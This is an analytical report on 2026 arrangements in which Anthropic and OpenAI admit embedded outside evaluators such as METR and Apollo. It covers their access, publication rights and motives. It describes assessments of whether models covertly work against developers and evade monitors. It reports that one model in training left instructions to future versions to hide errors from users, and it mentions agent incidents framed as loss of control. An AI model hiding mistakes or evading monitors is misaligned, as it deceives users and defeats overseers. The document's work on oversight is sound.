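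### Research with a developer and assessment of one

Researchers studying scheming and developers trying to prevent it both benefit from good experiments, and close collaboration improves those experiments. An assessor has a different job, which includes telling the public when the developer is wrong. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that this section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the small sample and the wording of a staff survey on which Anthropic had relied. A fellow waiting to hear about a job at the developer would find it hard to publish such criticism of a mentor's colleagues. Readers would also find it hard to trust a fellow who reported no problems.

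Fellowships and MATS are therefore suited to research, including research that assessors can use later. Anthropic's fellows worked on Petri, a tool for auditing models, and an independent evaluator can run such a tool without a relationship with the fellows' mentors. Residents can study internal models if their team allows it, but as employees they don't provide an outside check.

Contractors can do research on internal models that no public programme supports, and their findings can be uncomfortable for the host, as Greenblatt's were. But if the developer controls which findings are published, readers can't treat a contractor's published work as an assessment of the company. Greenblatt would have preferred a more specific contract, either with him or between Redwood and Anthropic. Such a contract could settle publication rights before the work starts and have the researcher's own organisation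 pay the salary. The teams that METR and Apollo have placed inside developers are closer to that arrangement than any fellowship is.

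## Embedded evaluators with employee-level access

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the company but remain employed by another organisation. Anthropic opened many of its internal systems to one nonprofit, METR, while OpenAI gave four organisations access to particular models and records to answer specific questions.

### The promises of 12 September

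The idea came to prominence through *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay about slowing down AI development in which Amodei (2026) called on every frontier developer to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". The evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and their training. Amodei thought any promise to slow down would need this kind of verification, and he committed Anthropic to it without waiting for its rivals.

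Anthropic was already publishing model cards and risk reports that ran to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), which translates parts of his essay into Spanish, the evaluators would get desks, entry badges, company computers and permissions like those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. They would talk directly to employees and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

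Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X the same day. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and promised that OpenAI would adopt it too. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes the reply as brief and short of an endorsement of Amodei's full plan. Neither account mentions a team size, a duration or publication rights, so exactly what Altman had promised was open to dispute.

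Some reports also made Anthropic's promise sound bigger than the essay did. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) used the word "permanent", whereas the essay's word, "ongoing", doesn't rule out an end.

### METR's access to Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams, Reuters reported. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. These conversations may help an assessor as much as the hardware does, because an engineer can point out a problem that nobody has written down.

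METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information (such as confidential advice from Anthropic's lawyers) or model architecture. The lack of customer data probably does little harm to most assessments, although customers' conversations would help METR study how models behave in real use. Legal privilege could be a bigger problem, because a company's lawyers often direct the internal investigation after a serious incident, and some of what they learn may then be privileged. Withholding model architecture protects some of Anthropic's most valuable secrets, but it also stops METR from checking how much unwritten reasoning a model's design allows, the worry that Astra raised at OpenAI.

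CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an earlier version of the Reuters story, describes a narrower limit on architecture. It refers to "certain model architecture details" that Anthropic can remove from a publication. If that is right, METR could at least see some of the design, check a claim about it and publish the result, whereas under the later version it would have to rely on what Anthropic tells it.

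Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was removed. Suppose METR wrote that a model had hidden its mistakes while working for a customer, and Anthropic removed several paragraphs as customer data. METR could respond that the missing paragraphs affect how serious the incident looks, and that most of them didn't identify anyone. Readers wouldn't see the evidence, but they would know it existed and that METR objected to its removal. The reported terms don't include an arbitrator, so METR's main leverage is the embarrassment a public objection could cause Anthropic.

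METR had less freedom when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release in September. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. It isn't clear whether the October terms also apply to pre-release tests like this one.

METR doesn't depend on Anthropic for money. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it takes no payment for its work with developers, though it has accepted access and tokens from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In August, METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. Anthropic could presumably still end METR's access, which METR can't buy elsewhere.

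Six people is a small team for a company of Anthropic's size. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, argues in comments published by Global Security Mag that they will spend most of their time just keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. He wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, called the agreement the best news he had seen all week.

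Krell is right about coverage. Six people can investigate a few questions well, but readers shouldn't take their silence on everything else as reassurance.

Security doesn't seem to be a strong reason for keeping the team this small. If 1,000 employees had similar access and each evaluator were as risky as one employee, six evaluators would raise the existing risk of a leak by about 0.6%, and 30 would raise it by about 3%. METR also assesses OpenAI, so Anthropic might reasonably consider METR's staff more likely than its own employees to carry a secret to a rival. But even if each evaluator were five times as risky as an employee, six would raise the risk by only about 3%.

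### Anthropic's three tiers

METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing, and in October it was the only evaluator at that level. Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The third level adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those at the second.

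SecureBio is at the first level. It published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Prior approval is easier to justify here than in most fields, since a careless paragraph about a biological weapon could help someone build one. But at the second level, Anthropic could redact that paragraph without being able to block the whole review.

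Faculty's level is less clear. In September Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty leads the work, which includes model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. A month later Anthropic said all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Faculty must therefore have been below the third level, but the press reports don't show whether it was at the first or the second.

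Accenture also has closer commercial ties to Anthropic than METR does. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide contrasts this with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's tiers measure access and publication rights, so a high tier doesn't by itself mean an evaluator is independent.

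### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It describes them as a first phase concentrating on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Zvi quotes the terms at length:

| Assessor | Question | Access | Reported length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect it? | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, records of interventions, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Four months, with a team of six |
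| METR | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its own monitors missed? | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at training and test tasks, and monitoring records, all from that run | Not reported |
| Transluce | How good are the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training? | Selected public and unreleased models, the tests and their results, and documents supporting OpenAI's safety arguments | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
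| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own platform | Not reported |

Apollo's assessment, the most fully described, will test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions that OpenAI has already found a case of this kind, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. To look for such behaviour, Apollo will be able to examine the results of training runs, including the model's rewards and, where available, its reasoning, and to send prompts to intermediate checkpoints.

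METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only for one training run. It had proposed a broad survey of misalignment and wanted to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". The two organisations have preliminarily agreed on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but haven't decided what it will cover.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its assessment could therefore improve OpenAI's tests of those models without the public learning how any of them performed. The follow-up planned for 2027 would give Transluce access to more models and to information about how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions.

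Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

### What Apollo can publish

Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives in training and one on the other three claims. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. This is an improvement on the summer's pilot, after which METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

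The rule on conversations with staff is more restrictive. If, for example, an engineer tells Apollo that the team switched off a monitor for two days to meet a deadline, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It can look for a log that proves the claim or ask OpenAI for a formal attestation. If Apollo finds no log and OpenAI declines, Apollo can report only that OpenAI refused an attestation and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

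OpenAI also chooses the employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo has to send any follow-up about confidential information through OpenAI.

There are decent reasons for some of these rules. An engineer might be mistaken or reveal a secret while trying to help, and a formal attestation is better evidence than an anonymous remark. But unrecorded problems that staff know about are among the main things an assessor can learn only from inside, and the rules give OpenAI a lot of control over whether the public hears about them.

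### The two companies compared

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six from Apollo; no figures reported for the others |
| Length | "Ongoing" under Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | One agreed topic for each assessor |
| Models and records | Roughly what internal risk-assessment teams can use | Selected models, checkpoints, data and source code, depending on the assessment |
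| Withheld | Customer data, privileged information, architecture | For Apollo, anything OpenAI holds back for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| Staff | Encouraged to share information | For Apollo, only authorised employees chosen by OpenAI |
| Publication | No veto over findings | Apollo can publish conclusions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, open to public dispute | For Apollo, confidential information, including supporting evidence, with the effects explained |

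METR has much more freedom to follow up something unexpected at Anthropic than Apollo has at OpenAI. A METR evaluator who hears about a strange incident can ask the people involved and look it up in Anthropic's systems. Apollo can do this only if the incident falls within the agreed claims, models and dates. But OpenAI's assessors may learn more about how a model was made, because OpenAI is willing to show them source code.

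### OpenAI's terms and Altman's promise

OpenAI presents the agreements as the start of a longer programme and plans further embedded work with several organisations. In a blog post that ITPro quotes, it promises assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". OpenAI argues that nobody has yet standardised the norms for such assessments, and that its rules balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the assessors' independence.

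The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October had told the company's leaders in an open letter that they expected a retreat. KJZZ reported that Balesni feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. OpenAI replied on 9 October that it was finalising contracts and was "committed to embedding external assessors", in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. The statement doesn't mention employee-level access.

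Balesni's fear about METR didn't come true, but all three researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. They argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. Balesni recalls asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" in his last week at the company, when outside assessors were negotiating for small improvements in access even though Altman had already promised employee-like access.

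Zvi lists some ways the assessors' access differs from an employee's: the pilots are short, the assessors can't use the company's Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first job Amodei gave embedded evaluators. OpenAI doesn't mention Altman's promise and links the programme instead to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September in which six technology companies accepted independent assessments. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, calls METR's assignment extremely narrow, though he thinks the collaborations are reasonable as a first step.

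The former employees have an obvious grievance, but most of these criticisms rest on terms that OpenAI or its assessors published. OpenAI's best answer is that its own staff can't see everything either. A safety researcher there may have no access to an architecture team's files, so "employee-like" access need not be unlimited. But an employee can usually message a colleague to ask what happened without the company choosing which colleague, and doesn't normally lose access after six weeks.

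METR had asked to study internal incidents, and the absence of that work is harder to defend. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, and the state's attorney general alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. OpenAI may be able to rebut the allegation, but a credible outside account of the incidents would have been useful to everyone, including OpenAI if the allegation is exaggerated.

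OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise yet. It has done part of what Amodei proposed, because outsiders will study training as well as finished models. It could do most of the rest by renewing the pilots, letting assessors approach staff freely, and asking one assessor to check its safety commitments.

Anthropic has come closer, but Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from early December, argues that neither company is giving the full employee-like access it promised. Zvi blames intellectual property, which makes such access "expensive and annoying" even for a company that means well.

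### Results by December

At the end of 2026, there was little evidence by which to judge the agreements. METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings on 20 October and one on automated AI research on 5 November. The reviews may have benefited from the new access, but their publication isn't evidence that they did. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports since October 2025, and the first of the new reviews appeared only five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team.

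OpenAI's assessors had had little time to finish any work. Even if Transluce began on the day of signing, its six weeks would run until 28 December, and Apollo's four months would run until mid-March 2027. Apollo didn't announce a start date.

The main proposal to change the terms came from Amodei (2026), whose *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, includes embedded evaluators among five principles for a law on frontier AI. It also reports that Anthropic's embedded evaluators have started work. A legal requirement could make it harder for a developer to end the access after an unwelcome report, but it would help less if the developer could still choose the evaluator and the questions.

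### What the terms imply about security

Within about two months of the September promises, both companies had found terms that let outsiders see much of what developers had usually kept private, including internal monitoring records, unreleased models and training details. They relied on fairly ordinary precautions, such as company laptops, small named teams and a right to redact. Security was therefore a reason to set conditions on this kind of access rather than refuse it entirely.

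Few of the reported restrictions concern the theft of weights. Anthropic's exclusions cover customers, lawyers and architecture, and the limits on Apollo mostly concern which questions it can ask, whom it can talk to and what it can publish. Presumably the companies think their ordinary controls already stop an evaluator from copying a model, as they are supposed to stop an employee. They still worry about what an evaluator might remember or publish.

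Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR but keeps its architecture secret, while OpenAI is willing to show source code but restricts conversations. If security needs determined these restrictions, two companies facing similar threats would probably protect similar things. The contrast isn't conclusive, because the companies may have different secrets and OpenAI had just been through a leak investigation. But a developer that calls a restriction unavoidable has to explain why its closest rival can operate without it.

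This does not prove that the arrangements are safe. They are only weeks old, and a competitor that learned something useful from an evaluator would have good reason to keep it secret. The developers also chose organisations they already knew. The agreements are good evidence that a vetted specialist can work inside a developer on acceptable terms, but weaker evidence that a university group that has never handled an unreleased model could do the same.

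### Assessors and researchers

These agreements give outside groups access to assess the developer, not to use its internal models for their own research. OpenAI promises Apollo and Transluce the tools and computing power they need for independent testing, and METR's staff can use Anthropic's internal tools, which may well include unreleased models. But nothing in the reported terms lets METR use those models to speed up its other projects, and a group that isn't assessing the company gets no access.

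Goodfire is the closest to an exception, because its researchers will apply their own speciality to OpenAI's models and publish some of the results. But the work is meant to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. A team that wanted to do something else, such as use an unreleased model to search for flaws in published alignment methods, would need a separate agreement.

Access under that agreement should be easier to protect than METR's, because the team would only need to sample from the model with safeguards on. But the team would need far more computing power than a six-person assessment does, and the developer would get no report on its own safety in return.

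## Do the stated reasons keep safety research under developers' control?

Developers decide which outsiders can study their internal models, which questions they can ask and for how long. Some critics conclude that these restrictions leave safety research under the developers' control, whatever the companies intend. Others make the stronger claim that the companies want this control and use security and trade secrets as a pretext.

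The weaker claim, that withholding models leaves safety research under developers' control, comes close to simply describing the situation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argues in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. Even a company that turned down every request for honest security reasons would still be the only one able to study its best models. The stronger claim, that developers withhold models in order to keep this control, is about motive, so it needs more evidence.

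A developer's stated reason for withholding information can be both true and convenient. If OpenAI cuts a paragraph about Astra's architecture from an assessor's report, rivals lose a useful hint and the public loses evidence about how much the model can reason out of sight. OpenAI might welcome both results, and an outsider couldn't tell which one motivated the cut.

Bayes' rule shows how little such a case should change anyone's mind. If someone starts with certain odds that control is the main motive rather than security, then after seeing some evidence E the odds become

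new odds = old odds × P(E | control) / P(E | security)

To judge whether a company is driven by control or security, critics need cases in which the two motives would lead it to behave differently. Suppose, using invented figures, that the two motives seem equally likely at first. If a control-driven company would refuse a particular request 90% of the time and a security-driven one 80% of the time, a refusal raises the probability of control from 50% to only 53%. If a control-driven company would delete an embarrassing but non-secret passage 50% of the time and a security-driven one 5% of the time, a deletion raises that probability from 50% to 91%.

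### What each motive predicts

| | If security drives the limits | If control drives the limits |
|---|---|---|
| What the limits depend on | The form of access, such as prompts, activations or weights | The topic, and whether the results will be public |
| How the developer chooses researchers | By their security and skill | By how friendly they are likely to be |
| What happens when safeguards improve | The limits ease | The limits stay, or the developer finds new reasons for them |
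| How the developer treats findings | It removes the same kinds of detail from good and bad news | It removes more of the bad news |

Commercial secrecy makes the comparison harder. A company worried about rivals has good reason to check reports before publication and to be selective about who works in its offices. Those limits are evidence of control only when they go beyond what is needed to protect a secret.

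A developer that is rushing to release a model can also appear to be controlling research on it. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Shortening a test does little to prevent theft, but a launch date explains the short test at least as well as a wish to hide something.

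### Limits on the topic

Some restrictions do depend on the form of access. None of the autumn 2026 agreements is known to include a copy of the weights, and Anthropic's new containment rules apply to every outside organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards.

Other restrictions depend on the topic being studied. OpenAI left internal incidents out of METR's assignment and won't let Transluce publish results about internal-only models. Neither restriction makes a model harder to steal. Incident records could contain secrets, but so could the training and monitoring records that OpenAI was willing to show METR. Developers are also willing to let selected customers prompt unreleased models but offer no similar programme to safety researchers, which fits poorly with a policy based on the form of access.

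### The negotiations of October 2026

In September Amodei promised evaluators freedom to publish, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

Reuters reported, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for more in private. Two people familiar with the talks said that as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October in its talks with some evaluators.

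The sources said the companies feared that embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw a type of contract already in use that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

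Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all its discussions. When it already knew the evaluators, it said, it had made clear to them that they controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

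Reuters reports that on 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced its terms with METR, which include no veto over findings.

Watching evaluators and keeping them away from competitors are sensible but expensive precautions against leaks. A developer doesn't need editorial control over a whole report to protect its secrets, because it can remove only the sentences that contain them. Anthropic's security can't have changed much between 5 and 8 October. If the company could later accept METR's freedom to publish, it hadn't needed the stricter terms to keep its secrets safe.

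One innocent explanation is that company lawyers often open a negotiation by asking for as much as they can. Technology companies routinely forbid their partners to share information without consent. The account of the talks also rests on anonymous sources, and only one of them described the change. Reuters published its story the following week, so publication didn't cause the change, though the reporters' questions may have contributed.

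Anthropic's rule for new evaluators is harder to justify on security grounds. New evaluators are more likely to publish a secret by accident, but redactions would also prevent that.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

METR and Redwood described their working conditions during their inquiry at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The investigators spent six days on site over three visits, and OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

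The inquiry covered the agents' activity from 7 to 13 July. Critics complained that the activity had begun earlier and continued afterwards, and that the investigators couldn't look into whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators also couldn't prompt the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

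METR and Redwood accepted OpenAI's redactions and also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, which included about $400,000 worth of tokens for analysing the transcripts.

These conditions support different explanations. The lock on the main model looks like a security measure, since OpenAI applied it to insiders as well. The missing transcripts might reflect reluctance or disorganised records, and OpenAI did provide more when the investigators asked. The limited period is harder to defend as protecting secrets, because logs from the week before would probably have revealed similar information. But six days was very little time to review a huge number of transcripts, so a narrow scope may have been the only way to finish.

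The investigators acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this risk had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. OpenAI didn't have to request this. An assessor who wants the next company to allow an investigation may soften a sentence unprompted, and the public can't see what it would otherwise have said.

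METR has disclosed a similar pressure elsewhere. NPR quotes its statement that work with non-public models and free use of the companies' products incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

### How developers have treated criticism

Anthropic's dealings with METR are good evidence against the stronger claim. METR criticised the company's February 2026 risk report and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. METR wrote that, on the report's evidence alone, it would likely disagree with the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

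Anthropic had given METR non-public material for this review. METR published its original criticism alongside an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. Anthropic later gave METR the deepest access of any outside evaluator, which a company that mainly wanted friendly assessors would be unlikely to do.

OpenAI also invited METR back. Their November agreement came less than three months after the report on the Hugging Face attack, though METR got a narrower assignment than it had proposed.

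But METR's criticism of Anthropic was fairly mild. METR agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence, including METR's own tests, had since shown that the model couldn't automate research in key fields. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how the company would treat an evaluator who concluded, shortly before a launch, that its best model was too dangerous to use.

Outsiders also can't check whether developers redact good and bad news equally, because they never see the missing passages. Evaluators could record each redaction a developer requests, the reason given, and whether the passage reflected well or badly on the company. They could then publish the totals once a year without revealing secrets. If developers removed 10% of favourable passages and 40% of unfavourable ones, they would have to explain the difference.

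### Whether the limits have eased

Evidence from before 2026 gives critics some support. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined the programmes of OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection. They found that developers mostly involved outsiders in pre-release testing where it suited the companies' internal risk priorities. They concluded that developers act as gatekeepers, which lets them favour research that matches their priorities or threatens their business less.

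The finding shows what gatekeepers can do, and a programme can match a company's priorities even if nobody rejected an awkward proposal. But Harrington and Vermeulen attribute the refusal to share training data to legal and reputational risks as well as competition. The motive critics suspect is much closer to protecting a reputation than to preventing theft.

In 2024, companies could also suspend researchers for testing their public models, and few had a proper way to appeal. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) warns that broad terms of service, such as bans on "reverse engineering", can deter people from looking for flaws. It recommends a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to take legal action against researchers who work in good faith and follow the rules.

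Access has widened a lot since then. OpenAI is now willing to show chosen assessors source code and training data, and Anthropic resumed outside cyber tests in August once it had new containment rules. If security was the reason for the limits, we would expect them to ease as protections improved. But public pressure also grew over the same months, after the summer's incidents and Amodei's essay, so a company that cared only about its reputation might have opened up in the same way.

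The weaker claim is right on this evidence, because developers still set the scope, choose the assessors and can end the arrangement. The stronger claim explains the push for editorial control and some of the narrow assignments better than security does, but it doesn't explain Anthropic's openness to METR. Motives can also differ within a large company, where many people make these decisions, and a communications team can use a security engineer's sincere worry as an excuse to keep control.

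### The evaluators' open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) on 18 September, six days after Amodei's and Altman's promises. More than 100 people had signed it at publication and more than 200 by mid-October. They include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Yejin Choi and Arvind Narayanan, and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. Leaders of several evaluators also signed, all in a personal capacity.

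The signatories set five minimum conditions:

- **Independence:** Evaluators keep full editorial control, and developers don't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
- **Variety:** Developers embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements.
- **Transparency:** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board.
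- **Protection from retaliation:** Evaluators are safe from vindictive lawsuits, and their funding continues after an unflattering report.
- **Access:** Evaluators can use the same relevant systems, data, tools and spaces as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to staff one to one.

The signatories would let developers redact published reports to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, as long as the redaction process has a time limit. They would let developers withhold only sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties from evaluators. A developer could therefore cut its architecture from a published report but not hide it from the evaluator. Anthropic's terms with METR fall short of this standard for evaluators' access, and so does OpenAI's control over which employees Apollo can talk to.

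The letter offers less to researchers who want to use an internal model for their own projects. It supports "additional, broader forms of access for independent researchers" but sets no conditions for that access.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, questions whether the Forum's members meet their own first condition. He traces money from investors in AI companies to evaluators, through charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work. He compares this to oil companies' shareholders paying for the inspection of oil companies. Staff also move between AI companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, for example, worked for OpenAI and for the philanthropic adviser Longview before co-founding Guidelight, one of the organisations Bak-Coleman discusses.

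He doesn't show that these ties changed any finding, and says his point concerns the structure and how the public sees it rather than individuals. METR's own conflict-of-interest policy similarly depends on whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR has disclosed that some people who worked on an evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Such ties are hard to avoid partly because the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, so most people with the necessary skills will have had some contact with the companies.

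If the public doesn't trust the evaluators, better terms from the developers won't fix that. Someone other than the developers, and preferably other than the evaluators' usual funders, would have to choose the evaluators.

### Who else could decide

| Arrangement | Who decides on access | What it would require on confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Bank-style examiners | A government supervisor | Legal duties of secrecy for examiners, and protection for privileged documents |
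| Illinois' audit law, SB 315 | The law requires an audit, and the auditor needs enough access to complete it | Confidential evidence for the auditor, and rules on what a public summary can omit |
| White House accord | The developer | Nothing specific, so each contract sets the terms |
| Neutral selection body | The body, after hearing the developer's objections | Vetted researchers, secure working arrangements, and someone who can rule on claims of secrecy |

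Anthropic compares METR to American bank examiners, who work for public agencies with a legal right to see a bank's records. A bank can't dismiss its examiners. By law, it can also give its supervisor a confidential legal document without losing the right to withhold it from others. A similar rule for AI could remove one reason Anthropic keeps such documents from METR.

The bank model would do less to get findings published. US bank examiners' reports and ratings are confidential, and the public mostly learns of a problem when a regulator takes formal action. AI developers might prefer that arrangement to the open letter's terms. The company would no longer decide who gets access, but outside scientists would still have nothing to check.

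Illinois will instead require audits with published summaries. According to MINT Research, the governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the requirement will apply from 1 January 2028 to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. AVERI, the nonprofit auditor that took part in Google's enclave trials, endorsed the bill. AVERI argues in its own framework, which has 47 co-authors, that a credible audit needs deep and secure access to non-public information.

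A legal duty makes it harder for a company to refuse every assessor, but it doesn't necessarily stop the company from picking a lenient one. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too. The summary could also lead to new disputes over redaction, unless the auditor decides what it includes.

The White House accord sets no rules for the independent reviews that its signatories accepted. Developers therefore keep about as much control over safety research as they had before, although a developer that hires no reviewers has slightly more to explain.

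Federal involvement so far also shows that a government can be as secretive as a company. The administration finished its voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models by 1 August, but only a few people had seen it, according to Semafor. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a letter from advocacy groups dated 9 September, asked the president to publish the framework.

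Harrington and Vermeulen recommend that a body independent of the developers run a researcher access programme. The EU's Digital Services Act already sets up a similar system for social media. Researchers who want data from a very large platform apply to a national regulator, which vets them and requests the data from the platform. The platform can object that sharing the data would create a serious security weakness or expose trade secrets, but it has to suggest another way to provide the information, and the regulator decides. Harrington and Vermeulen think the law could cover AI models that such platforms build into their products, though it wasn't designed for unreleased models.

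A body of this kind for frontier models would need funding that doesn't depend on its decisions. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. That would make assessors less dependent on the companies they examine. But the Frontier Model Forum belongs to the developers, so it shouldn't also choose who gets the money.

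Confidentiality would have to protect evaluators as well as developers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people can't fully trust an evaluation if the evaluator has no privacy from the developer. A neutral body could keep the evaluator's unpublished test questions from the developer, and the developer's secrets from the evaluator's other clients.

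The body could approve the researcher and the question while the developer hosted the work on the developer's own servers, so the body wouldn't need to hold any models. It would need to see secrets only if a developer claimed a request was too dangerous to grant, and then one or two cleared engineers could review the evidence. An applicant who wanted an internal model to help with alignment experiments could use the same process as an evaluator, an option that neither the bank model nor an audit law offers.
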